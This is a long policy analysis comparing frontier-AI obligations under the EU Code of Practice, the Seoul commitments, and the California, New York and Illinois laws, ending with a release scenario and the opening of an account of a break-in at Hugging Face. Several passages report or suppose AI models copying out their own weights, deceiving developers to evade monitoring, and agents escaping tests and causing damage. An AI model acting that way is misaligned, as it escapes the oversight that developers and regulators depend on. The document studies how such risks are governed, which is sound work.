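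At least once a year after a release, the company must check whether the framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it, and record any failures and the reasons for them. This resembles the compliance reviews that Homewood and colleagues proposed, except that the company may do the review itself.

Britain's expectations come from the Seoul commitments, which also ask for a framework but do not require companies to review it annually or send anything to the British government. AISI discusses frameworks with developers in private.

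The Seoul commitments are stronger than the Code on publication. At Seoul, companies promised to publish their frameworks, while the Code requires them to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Code may let European officials see much more than British ones, but it could leave the public with less than the companies promised at Seoul.

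### Risk tiers and the decision to go ahead

The Code names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers. For each risk, the company must define measurable "systemic risk tiers", levels of danger based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be a level the model has not reached, so the company always has its next limit in writing.

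The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It has to leave a safety margin, because its tests may have missed something, users may find a way round its safeguards, or the model may improve after testing. If the risk is not acceptable, or soon won't be, the company must deal with it before going ahead, which can mean restricting, delaying or recalling the model.

The British expectation again comes from the Seoul text, under which companies set thresholds and hold back a model that would exceed them. The text does not list the risks or require a safety margin. Under both the Seoul text and the EU Code, however, the company decides how much risk is acceptable and whether its model is within the limit.

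This creates a problem for Anthropic, which signed the Code but has since stopped promising to pause when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. The Code makes no exception for companies without such a lead. As under the Seoul text, Anthropic could try to define its limits by the risk its model adds to that of competitors' models. But it would have to justify those limits to the AI Office, while no British body can demand such a justification.

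### The model report

A signatory must give the AI Office a report on each model by the time it releases the model in the EU. In the report, the company must explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that judgement wrong. It must also include the test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The random selection makes it harder for a company to show officials only the examples that suit it.

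The report also covers how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. For its most capable models, the company generally has to send an update at least every six months. It can black out passages only where national security law requires it, which could matter to American developers working with their own government.

The AI Office does not approve the model. It may receive the report on the day of launch, and it can accept the full version up to 15 business days later if it believes the company is acting in good faith. The company must still promptly send its reasons for going ahead.

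Britain does not require companies to send AISI a written case for releasing a model, though AISI may learn as much or more from testing the model. The closest provision in the Seoul text is the promise to share confidential detail with trusted actors "as appropriate". Britain also set no deadline for the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, which Google published late.

### Outside evaluators

Signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for systemic risk, as well as testing it themselves. One of the Code's two exceptions is for a model that is as safe as, or safer than, a suitable reference model. The company must know the reference model well, so it cannot easily rely on a competitor's closed one.

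The second exception applies if the company looks early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and fails to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Under either exception, the company must explain in its model report why no outside evaluator took part. A company could make the second exception more likely to apply by offering poor terms, but a large developer would struggle to claim that nobody suitable exists, because many organisations now do this work.

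Evaluators should get adequate access, including to the model version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. The Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most tests. After release, companies must give some outside evaluators free access and normally cannot delay publication of the results for more than 30 business days.

On the British side, companies consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" under the Seoul text. AISI goes further in practice by testing many leading models before release, but companies can refuse. Its plan allows one to two weeks for standard tests, much less than the Code's 20 business days.

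Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for digital policy, described outside testing as an obligation under the Act itself, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her description goes further than Article 55, which requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not say that an outsider must do it. The Code explicitly requires outside testing. Meta, which has not signed the Code, could therefore argue that thorough internal testing is enough.

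### Whether a test by AISI can count

A test by AISI can count as external evaluation under the Code if it meets the Code's standards. Samwald and colleagues define an independent evaluator as a person or body with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. The evaluator must also be free to reach its own conclusions. The Code does not require evaluators to be based in the EU, and it does not exclude governments.

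The British government funds AISI, which has the expertise the Code requires and routinely handles confidential models. AISI depends on developers for access, but so does every outside evaluator, so the definition can hardly exclude it on that ground. However, the terms of its agreements with developers are secret. If an agreement let a company control AISI's conclusions, testing under that agreement would not qualify.

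The test also has to cover the risk being assessed. AISI's work on Zero Energy is evidence about cyberattacks, not biological weapons or manipulation, so a developer would need further tests for those, from AISI or someone else. A four-day test might also be too short, although the Code gives 20 days as an example and GPT-6.2 Astra had already succeeded in every run. The AI Office does not appear to have published a decision on whether any particular AISI test is sufficient.

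The EU Code gives developers a reason to work with AISI that British law does not, because one test can help them in both the EU and Britain. This incentive is limited because a company can hire a private evaluator instead, unless the test requires secret information that only governments hold.

### Protecting the weights

The Code requires signatories to state which attackers their security should stop. The list must include at least disloyal insiders and a criminal group of about ten skilled professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The Code assumes that the group has strong tools of its own but no existing access to the company.

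Under the Code, a company should know where every copy of its model's weights is, encrypt them, check the background of staff who can reach them and review their access at least every six months. It should also put barriers around the model in case it tries to copy its own weights out. Companies can use other measures if they achieve the same result. A model is exempt if a more capable one is already free to download, since thieves would gain little from stealing it.

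A foreign intelligence service could mount an attack well beyond what this minimum covers. Under the Code, companies should also consider other likely attackers and their models' abilities, so a developer of the most dangerous systems should aim for stronger security, but no fixed standard requires it.

Britain's security expectations come from the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to invest in protecting their model weights. The companies mentioned insider threats but did not say how capable an attacker their security should stop. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add duties for data centres in Britain, but most leading developers keep their weights elsewhere.

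### Reporting serious incidents

The Code's deadlines start when a company learns that its model was involved in an incident, or has good reason to suspect it.

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cyber security breach, including theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
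| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights protections | 15 days |

The company reports to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities. It must describe the harm, the victims, the model and the chain of events. While the incident remains unresolved, it sends an update at least every four weeks. A final report, including an analysis of the cause, is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

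Companies can report only what they notice, so the deadlines are only as good as their monitoring. Companies should take near misses into account and include any relevant patterns in their reports, but there is no deadline for reporting a single near miss.

In early December 2026, neither the Seoul text nor British law set a matching expectation. The EU places the duty on the developer, whereas the 24-hour deadline in Britain's cyber bill applies to operators of services such as hospitals. Ministers have yet to write the rules under the disputed clause on AI agents.

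### What the Code took from Seoul

Several passages in the Code follow the Seoul commitments closely.

| Subject | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | EU Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the limits | "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached" | Tiers must be "measurable" |
| Going ahead | Companies "assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds" | Risks "are determined to be acceptable" |
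| Holding back | "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" | "not make the model available on the market", as necessary |
| Role of outsiders | Explain it, "if at all" | Describe "whether and, if so, by what process" they have influence |
| Resources | "sufficient resources" | "appropriate resources" |
| Changing the framework | Approaches "may evolve", with reasons published | A changelog of "how and why" it changed |

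Both the Code and the Seoul commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written, so their similarities do not prove that the Code's drafters copied from Seoul. The summit also had little influence on the duties in Article 55, because the European Parliament had approved the Act two months earlier. But the Act does not require a safety framework with thresholds. That part of the Code comes from the companies' own practice, which the Seoul commitments had helped to spread.

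Yoshua Bengio said at the time of the summit that other regulatory measures would have to accompany the promises. He later chaired one of the groups that wrote the Code's Safety and Security chapter.

The Code also addresses a weakness in the Seoul commitments, which leave the phrase "as appropriate" undefined. It uses "appropriate" often, but defines it as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A company that left out a measure because it was expensive would find it harder to call that appropriate under the Code than under the Seoul commitments.

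### What changed on 2 August 2026

The duties on new models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and order a company to reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains.

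The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, so the earlier date is more likely. Leading developers had to answer questions about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright and their training data.

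On 6 November the Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from tests. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes seemed not to know what their agents were doing.

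This is mixed evidence for the European system. A legal duty to report did not ensure that the developer told officials about every incident. But the Commission could follow up with formal questions backed by fines, while Onwurah, the British committee chair, wrote to ask a minister what reporting requirements existed.

Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. A Commission official said that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* suggests that this broad reading could lead to the first court battles over the Act.

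The Commission's reading makes sense as policy, because an attack harms its victim whether or not the model was on sale. Its legal basis is weaker, because the exemption depends on when a model reaches the market, not on where its effects are felt. Both companies signed the Code, which covers incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". This strengthens the Commission's moral case, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Act.

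Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted in mid-October that the Commission had only asked for information and had not found a breach. Some other press reports called the questions an investigation. On 9 November, Virkkunen still described formal investigations as a possible next step. No finding or fine under these rules appears to have followed by early December.

### Hands-on access in Brussels and London

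Unlike AISI, the AI Office has a legal right to examine models, but it does not appear to have hands-on access comparable to AISI's in practice. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself, for example when a company's documents don't settle whether the company is complying. A regulation in force since 10 August 2026 covers how companies must provide technical access and how the Commission appoints independent experts to help, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

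In September the European Commission was still building secure environments for testing the most advanced models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It has since appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing, Mätzler reports. The Commission has also sought outside contractors for technical AI safety work, including agent testing. AISI has tested more than 30 frontier models, whereas none of these Commission steps amounts to a published evaluation of one.

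The Decoder reported that an early draft of the Code named the AI Office among the bodies that might test a model before deployment. That would have brought the Office closer to AISI's role. The final text requires qualified independent evaluators but does not name the Office. The Office now uses its own evaluations mainly to enforce the law, while AISI tries to get access to models before launch so that it can help fix weaknesses and warn others.

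The EU AI Office can require developers to give it access to their models, but it may not yet be able to do much testing. AISI can test models extensively, but only when developers agree to give it access.

More access would not solve all of the Office's problems. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the Office enforces rules whose key terms companies still partly define. A developer chooses what "safe" means, which test result is conclusive and when to stop testing, and it does not have to disclose that these are choices. Lena proposes a public classification that would make these choices visible without telling companies what to choose.

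Her criticism is a little too strong for companies that signed the Code, because they must justify their risk limits to the Office and keep track of key decisions. But she is right that two developers can give good reasons for very different limits. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed a more direct remedy, placing EU safety teams inside the frontier laboratories. Such a team could watch developers make those decisions, but most of the laboratories are in the United States.

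## California, New York and Illinois beside British expectations

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the main duties in Illinois's SB 315 begin on 1 January 2028. The laws make developers publish documents and report dangers to state officials, but none requires them to let a government test a model before release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gets that access by agreement and may spend days attacking a model, but it has no power to penalise developers. California can penalise a company for breaking its own safety framework but has no right to examine the model.

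### Which developers and dangers California covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the copy of the Act in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). That is ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model, before the model is ready to sell.

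California's heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. This spares small companies the paperwork, but revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a developer's models are. A well-funded start-up could train a model as capable as OpenAI's and have no duty to publish a framework, though it would still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and can recommend changes to the legislature.

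According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, each of the three states' laws applies to any company whose models are accessible to users in that state, wherever the company is based, and so covers every major frontier developer in the world. Britain, by contrast, has no legal definition of a frontier developer.

Most of the Californian duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

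- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

On a plain reading, the second item does not cover a criminal who directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital, because a human is supervising the model. AISI's testing is broader here because it covers how far models help people commit cybercrime as well as what they do alone.

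### A framework the company must follow

A large developer in California must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights and the company's use of its own models. Most of this was already in the Seoul commitments. The legislature found that the major developers were publishing frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

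The duty to comply is the important addition, because although the Seoul signatories also promised to follow their frameworks, no British authority can take them to court if they don't. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for a repeat violation in New York, which adds $1,000 a day for failing to register.

California sets no minimum level of safety. A developer has to describe how it "approaches" each subject, and it chooses its own thresholds. This gives developers an incentive to promise less, so that they have less to violate. The Act partly offsets this by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The Seoul commitments contain no such rule.

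A large developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. At Seoul, companies promised to publish changes and the reasons for them but accepted no deadline.

### The report at release

California requires a transparency report from developers by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must state basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in a model card.

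The closest British expectation is the Seoul commitment to public transparency, which has no deadline. California's SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, with no exception for releases the company calls experimental, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the Act had been in force and the model had been trained with enough computation to qualify, Google would have had to publish its model card on launch day.

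A company may black out passages to protect trade secrets, its cyber security, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The Seoul commitments let a company leave out commercial information without telling readers that anything is missing.

California's definition of deployment excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation, so a developer can send AISI an unreleased model without having to publish its report early. New York's law and Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538* have the same exclusion.

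### Risks inside the company

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months unless the company specifies another reasonable schedule. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

Britain has no counterpart to California's quarterly summary, although AISI's directors warned the Prime Minister in November 2026 about companies using AI to build their next models. Such a summary would have given them regular evidence on that subject. Its value to California depends on who reads it, because it describes the company's own assessment, and an emergency office may not have people who can judge whether that assessment is any good. AISI has staff who could judge it, but AISI has no right to see it.

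### Reporting incidents

A frontier developer of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents.

The Act's definition is narrow, covering theft of model weights or loss of control over a model only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of even the most dangerous model, the developer would not have to report it under the Act unless someone was hurt. The EU Code expects developers to report such a theft within five days.

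The Act also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring or controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. This is the most forward-looking part of the definition, but a company can report the deception only if it notices it.

In early December 2026 Britain had no matching duty on developers.

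### Employees who raise concerns

SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish or silence them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the Act. Other staff can rely on California's general whistleblower law when they report violations.

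A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. An employee who uses it gets monthly updates, and directors and senior officers see the reports at least quarterly, except any that accuse them of wrongdoing. If an employee sues and shows that reporting a concern contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

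Britain relies on its general whistleblowing law, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. It protects workers who report a danger to health or safety, so an engineer in London who reported that a model could help make a pathogen would have a good claim to protection. The law also covers reports that a legal obligation has been breached, but the Seoul commitments are not legally binding. Someone who reported only that a company had ignored its own framework would therefore have a weaker claim in London than in San Francisco.

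### What New York does differently

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Amendments brought the act close to California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The main differences are in the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

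| Subject | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes that one has happened, or has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the company specifies | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the state accepts |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
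| Cost of oversight | No charge on developers | Large developers share it |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None in this Act |
| Annual official report on incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |

New York's 72-hour reporting deadline can begin once a company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If the deadline ran only from discovery, a company could spend weeks investigating a strange event before admitting that it had "discovered" an incident.

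New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement naming their significant owners and the people who will answer the state's questions. The filing portal opened on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and companies have until 1 January to register. The requirement resembles a licence, but officials do not assess a model before accepting the statement. Britain keeps no register of frontier developers.

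DIGIT, the new office that runs New York's scheme, is part of the state's financial regulator. It can add reporting and publication duties by regulation, such as requiring companies to send it their frameworks or more information after an incident. New York can therefore keep its law up to date without passing another one, which is relevant to the British government's worry that an AI statute would soon be obsolete. California's Act gives the state's emergency office no comparable power.

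Large developers pay for DIGIT's work, while British taxpayers pay for AISI and developers get its tests free. Charging developers would be fairer to taxpayers but hard to combine with a voluntary scheme, since a company could avoid the bill by declining the test.

The closest American state equivalent to AISI is a new centre at Binghamton University, also in New York. It will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It has $55 million in donations and capital, less than AISI spends in a year. The RAISE Act does not oblige developers to give it unreleased models, so the centre will probably need their consent, as AISI does.

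British officials might benefit from New York's incident reports, because DIGIT has discretion to pass them to "other governmental entities" and the Act does not limit the phrase to American ones. California's list of recipients includes the federal government and state agencies but no foreign government. It is unclear whether New York would share a report with AISI, particularly if the federal government objected.

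### The Illinois audit

Illinois adds an outside audit. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year "to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the law's safety framework provisions (DLA Piper, 2026). The auditor must report how far the company complied and make recommendations. The duty to have a framework starts on the same day, and the whistleblower rules start a year earlier, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

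Suppose a company's framework promises that outside experts will attack a model's safeguards before every launch. An auditor can ask for the experts' reports, compare their dates with the launch dates, and record a failure if the experts began work after a launch. If the framework promises outside testing "where appropriate", the auditor has much less to check.

Like the compliance reviews that Homewood and colleagues proposed, the audit does not judge whether the framework is good enough. An AISI test, by contrast, could show that a model is dangerous even when the developer followed every step of its procedure, but it would not reveal that the developer had skipped a step with a harmless model.

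Britain has no audit requirement, though Andy Burnham's proposed guardrails call for independent checks.

New York's RAISE bill as introduced would have required large developers to hire third-party auditors, but legislators removed that requirement during its passage, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Audits were much less controversial in Illinois, where the House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a summary by a company that sells technology to public bodies.

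### Publication without testing

California's SB 53 did not give AISI access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, but it probably required Anthropic to publish a summary of its risk assessment by the day of the launch. Giving the model to selected American organisations for use counts as deployment under the law, and the model probably exceeded the computing threshold. Anyone in Britain could read such a summary without an export control or White House request being lifted first.

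But the summary would contain only what Anthropic had found and chosen to include. AISI could not switch off the safeguards, try the model on its own simulated networks or warn British hospitals about a weakness Anthropic had missed. California's officials couldn't either. They can object if a company fails to publish its assessment or misleads the public about it, but they have no power to carry out their own.

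Researchers, journalists and rival companies can all examine a published framework, whereas AISI's agreements with developers are secret. A legal duty to publish also continues when relations between a government and a company go bad. Testing is better at finding dangers the developer has overlooked or would rather not discuss. A state that wanted both would need a law requiring publication and technical staff to run the tests, and Britain has only the staff.

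The American laws also weaken the economic case against a British statute. A company that already publishes a framework for California would spend very little to comply with a British law that required the same document, and would be unlikely to leave London over it. A British duty to submit models for testing would be a bigger step, because no American state has tried one.

### The first year of SB 53 and the choice of frameworks

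The public can see only part of how companies have complied with SB 53 in its first year. Internal-use summaries and incident reports are confidential, and the state does not have to produce anonymised reports on incidents until 2027. The first report could be uninformative even if companies have complied perfectly, because so few events meet the definition of an incident.

The published duties required little change from the leading developers, most of which already had frameworks and wrote model cards. But SB 53 has not stopped companies from loosening their promises. In February 2026, the law's second month in force, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The law permits such a change if the company publishes and justifies it on time.

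A developer could write one framework for Seoul, the EU and California, since all three call for thresholds, safeguards, security for the weights and a named process for deciding whether to go ahead. The framework would have to meet the strictest rule on each subject. It would need measurable risk tiers and an assessment of harmful manipulation to satisfy the EU Code; California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out harmful manipulation. The developer would also have to publish the framework in full, apart from permitted redactions, because California requires it, while the EU Code requires only a summary. Publishing it would also keep the promise made at Seoul, so Britain would benefit from California's law.

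Companies have a legal reason to write two documents instead. California can penalise a company for failing to follow its framework, so the company's lawyers may prefer to write a cautious document for the state and put more ambitious goals in a separate voluntary policy. The company could then abandon one of those goals without breaking its Californian framework. Readers comparing companies would need to check which document contains each promise.

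The New York and Illinois laws require little drafting beyond what California's requires. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized" and as a national standard in practice. Meta declined to sign the EU Code, but it cannot opt out of the state laws if its models are above the threshold.

### The White House accord

At the federal level, the United States relies on voluntary promises, as Britain does. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred term for AI) with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All six companies had made the Seoul commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent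 board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no regulatory requirement, though Trump called it morally binding.

The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which some accounts date to October, appears to be another name for the four-point plan. Duball used that name for the plan on 30 September in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Londono (2026) also treats it as voluntary self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*.

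The accord is more specific than the Seoul text about who should check a company's work. In early December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). That would put auditors in place a year before Illinois requires them. Unlike Illinois, the accord asks auditors to assess whether the controls work, not just whether the company followed its framework. But their reports go to the company's own board. The accord's four layers also omit the companies' Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous.

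Federal testing is voluntary too. In May 2026, however, the administration considered requiring government clearance before the release of some frontier models, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. That requirement would have gone further than anything in the three state laws or in Britain.

### Attempts to override the states

Congress and the President have both tried to limit state AI laws, but no federal statute had overridden them by 29 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). This matters for SB 53 because the Act does not apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it.

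The broadest attempt to block state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium in a budget bill, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove on 1 July 2025. That December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered "onerous". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that a particular law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

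Legal pressure can lead a state to weaken a law even without a judgment. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its broad AI Act with a weaker law before any court had ruled on challenges by xAI and the Justice Department. The suits may not have been the reason, and Colorado's Act dealt with a different subject from the frontier laws. But a state with a small budget might still prefer rewriting a law to defending it in court.

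The more serious threat to the frontier laws is in Congress. In June a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would have placed a three-year freeze on state rules about how developers build models. In return, large developers would have faced audits every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The two then moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July. It would require developers to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept independent review. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

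The bill would originally have barred states from adding new obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan instead proposed a federal "floor" that would leave more protective state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. New York's 72-hour deadline would probably survive if the federal deadline were longer. But if one law had a shorter deadline and the other a wider definition of an incident, somebody would have to decide which was more protective.

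Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued for a single national rule at a debate on 1 December, saying that companies should not have to follow 50 different ones and that small companies suffer most from the cost. The argument is weaker against these three laws, which are similar and place their heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to the proposed freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

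Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), it is still unclear what they will do about AI, and the states may move faster. If Congress replaced the state laws with weaker federal laws, British officials and researchers could lose some of the published frameworks and risk summaries that no British law requires.

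## One model release and one incident under each set of rules

### A release in February 2027

Suppose a Californian company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, 30 times the EU threshold for systemic risk and three times the threshold in the American state laws. The company earned $2 billion in 2026, so it counts as a large developer in California and New York. It has signed the EU Code but did not make the Seoul commitments. It plans to release the model in Britain, the EU, California and New York on Wednesday 17 February 2027.

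The European Commission hears about the model first, because the company must notify it within two weeks of knowing from its plans that training will cross the EU threshold. If the company makes those plans in August 2026, EU officials know about the model almost six months before the launch. No American state gets this kind of notice. Officials in California and New York might first read about the model in one of the company's quarterly summaries, if the company has assessed the risks of using the model internally. The company does not have to tell anyone in Britain about the model.

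The company must register in New York by 1 January 2027. It can also offer the model to the federal government. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* describes a voluntary review under Executive Order 14409, which gives officials up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it. The order forbids mandatory licensing. If only the government gets the model early, a full 30-day review would begin on 18 January.

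The company's outside evaluators should start by about 20 January to have the 20 business days the EU Code suggests. AISI could be one of them, and its test would be free. If the company prefers a private evaluator, AISI might not see the model until its British release on 17 February.

The company must approve its safety framework for the EU by 3 February and give the AI Office an unredacted copy by 10 February. The version for California and New York should already be on the company's website.

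On launch day the company publishes a transparency report, which can meet both US states' requirements. It also sends the AI Office a much more detailed model report, although the full version can arrive as late as 10 March if the company is acting in good faith. People in London can read the transparency report that morning, but not the model report.

| | Britain | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
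| Needed before release | Nothing | Notice to the Commission, safety framework, outside evaluation | Published safety framework | Published safety framework, disclosure statement |
| Needed on release day | Nothing | Model report, summary of training data | Transparency report | Transparency report |
| Officials who receive documents | AISI, if the company chooses | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services, for internal-use summaries | DIGIT, for internal-use summaries and the disclosure statement |
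| What the public sees | Whatever the company publishes elsewhere | Summary of training data, and sometimes of the framework | Framework and transparency report, with redactions | The same as in California |
| Government testing | AISI, by agreement | AI Office has a legal right | None | University centre, probably by agreement |
| Who can stop the release | Nobody, on grounds of the model's danger | The Commission, most likely afterwards | Nobody under SB 53 | The state, if the company has not registered |
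| Largest fine | None | $60 million | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

Illinois is not in the table because its main duties begin in 2028.

None of the four authorities approves the model in advance, though the Commission can act against it afterwards. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year of EU enforcement, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He thinks an order to stop using a system until the company can prove compliance could hurt more than a fine.

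The size of the fines supports him. This company earns $2 billion a year, or $1 million about every four and a half hours, so California's $1 million penalty would hardly affect its decision to launch. The EU maximum of 3% of turnover equals about 11 days of revenue, which is a serious cost, but a company that expected the model to double its sales might still accept it.

If the Commission ordered the model off the EU market a week later, the company could keep selling it in Britain. The British government has rejected the emergency shutdown power that peers proposed for the cyber bill. According to Mondaq, the Cabinet Office told BBC News that the country cannot "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere. That is a fair objection to relying on a shutdown power, but it does not explain why Britain should have no power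 over a model on sale there. The American government is the one most likely to keep the model from British customers. Its export controls took two Anthropic models off the world market in June 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack computer systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, which did most of the damage, was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test and meant to keep the models off the internet.

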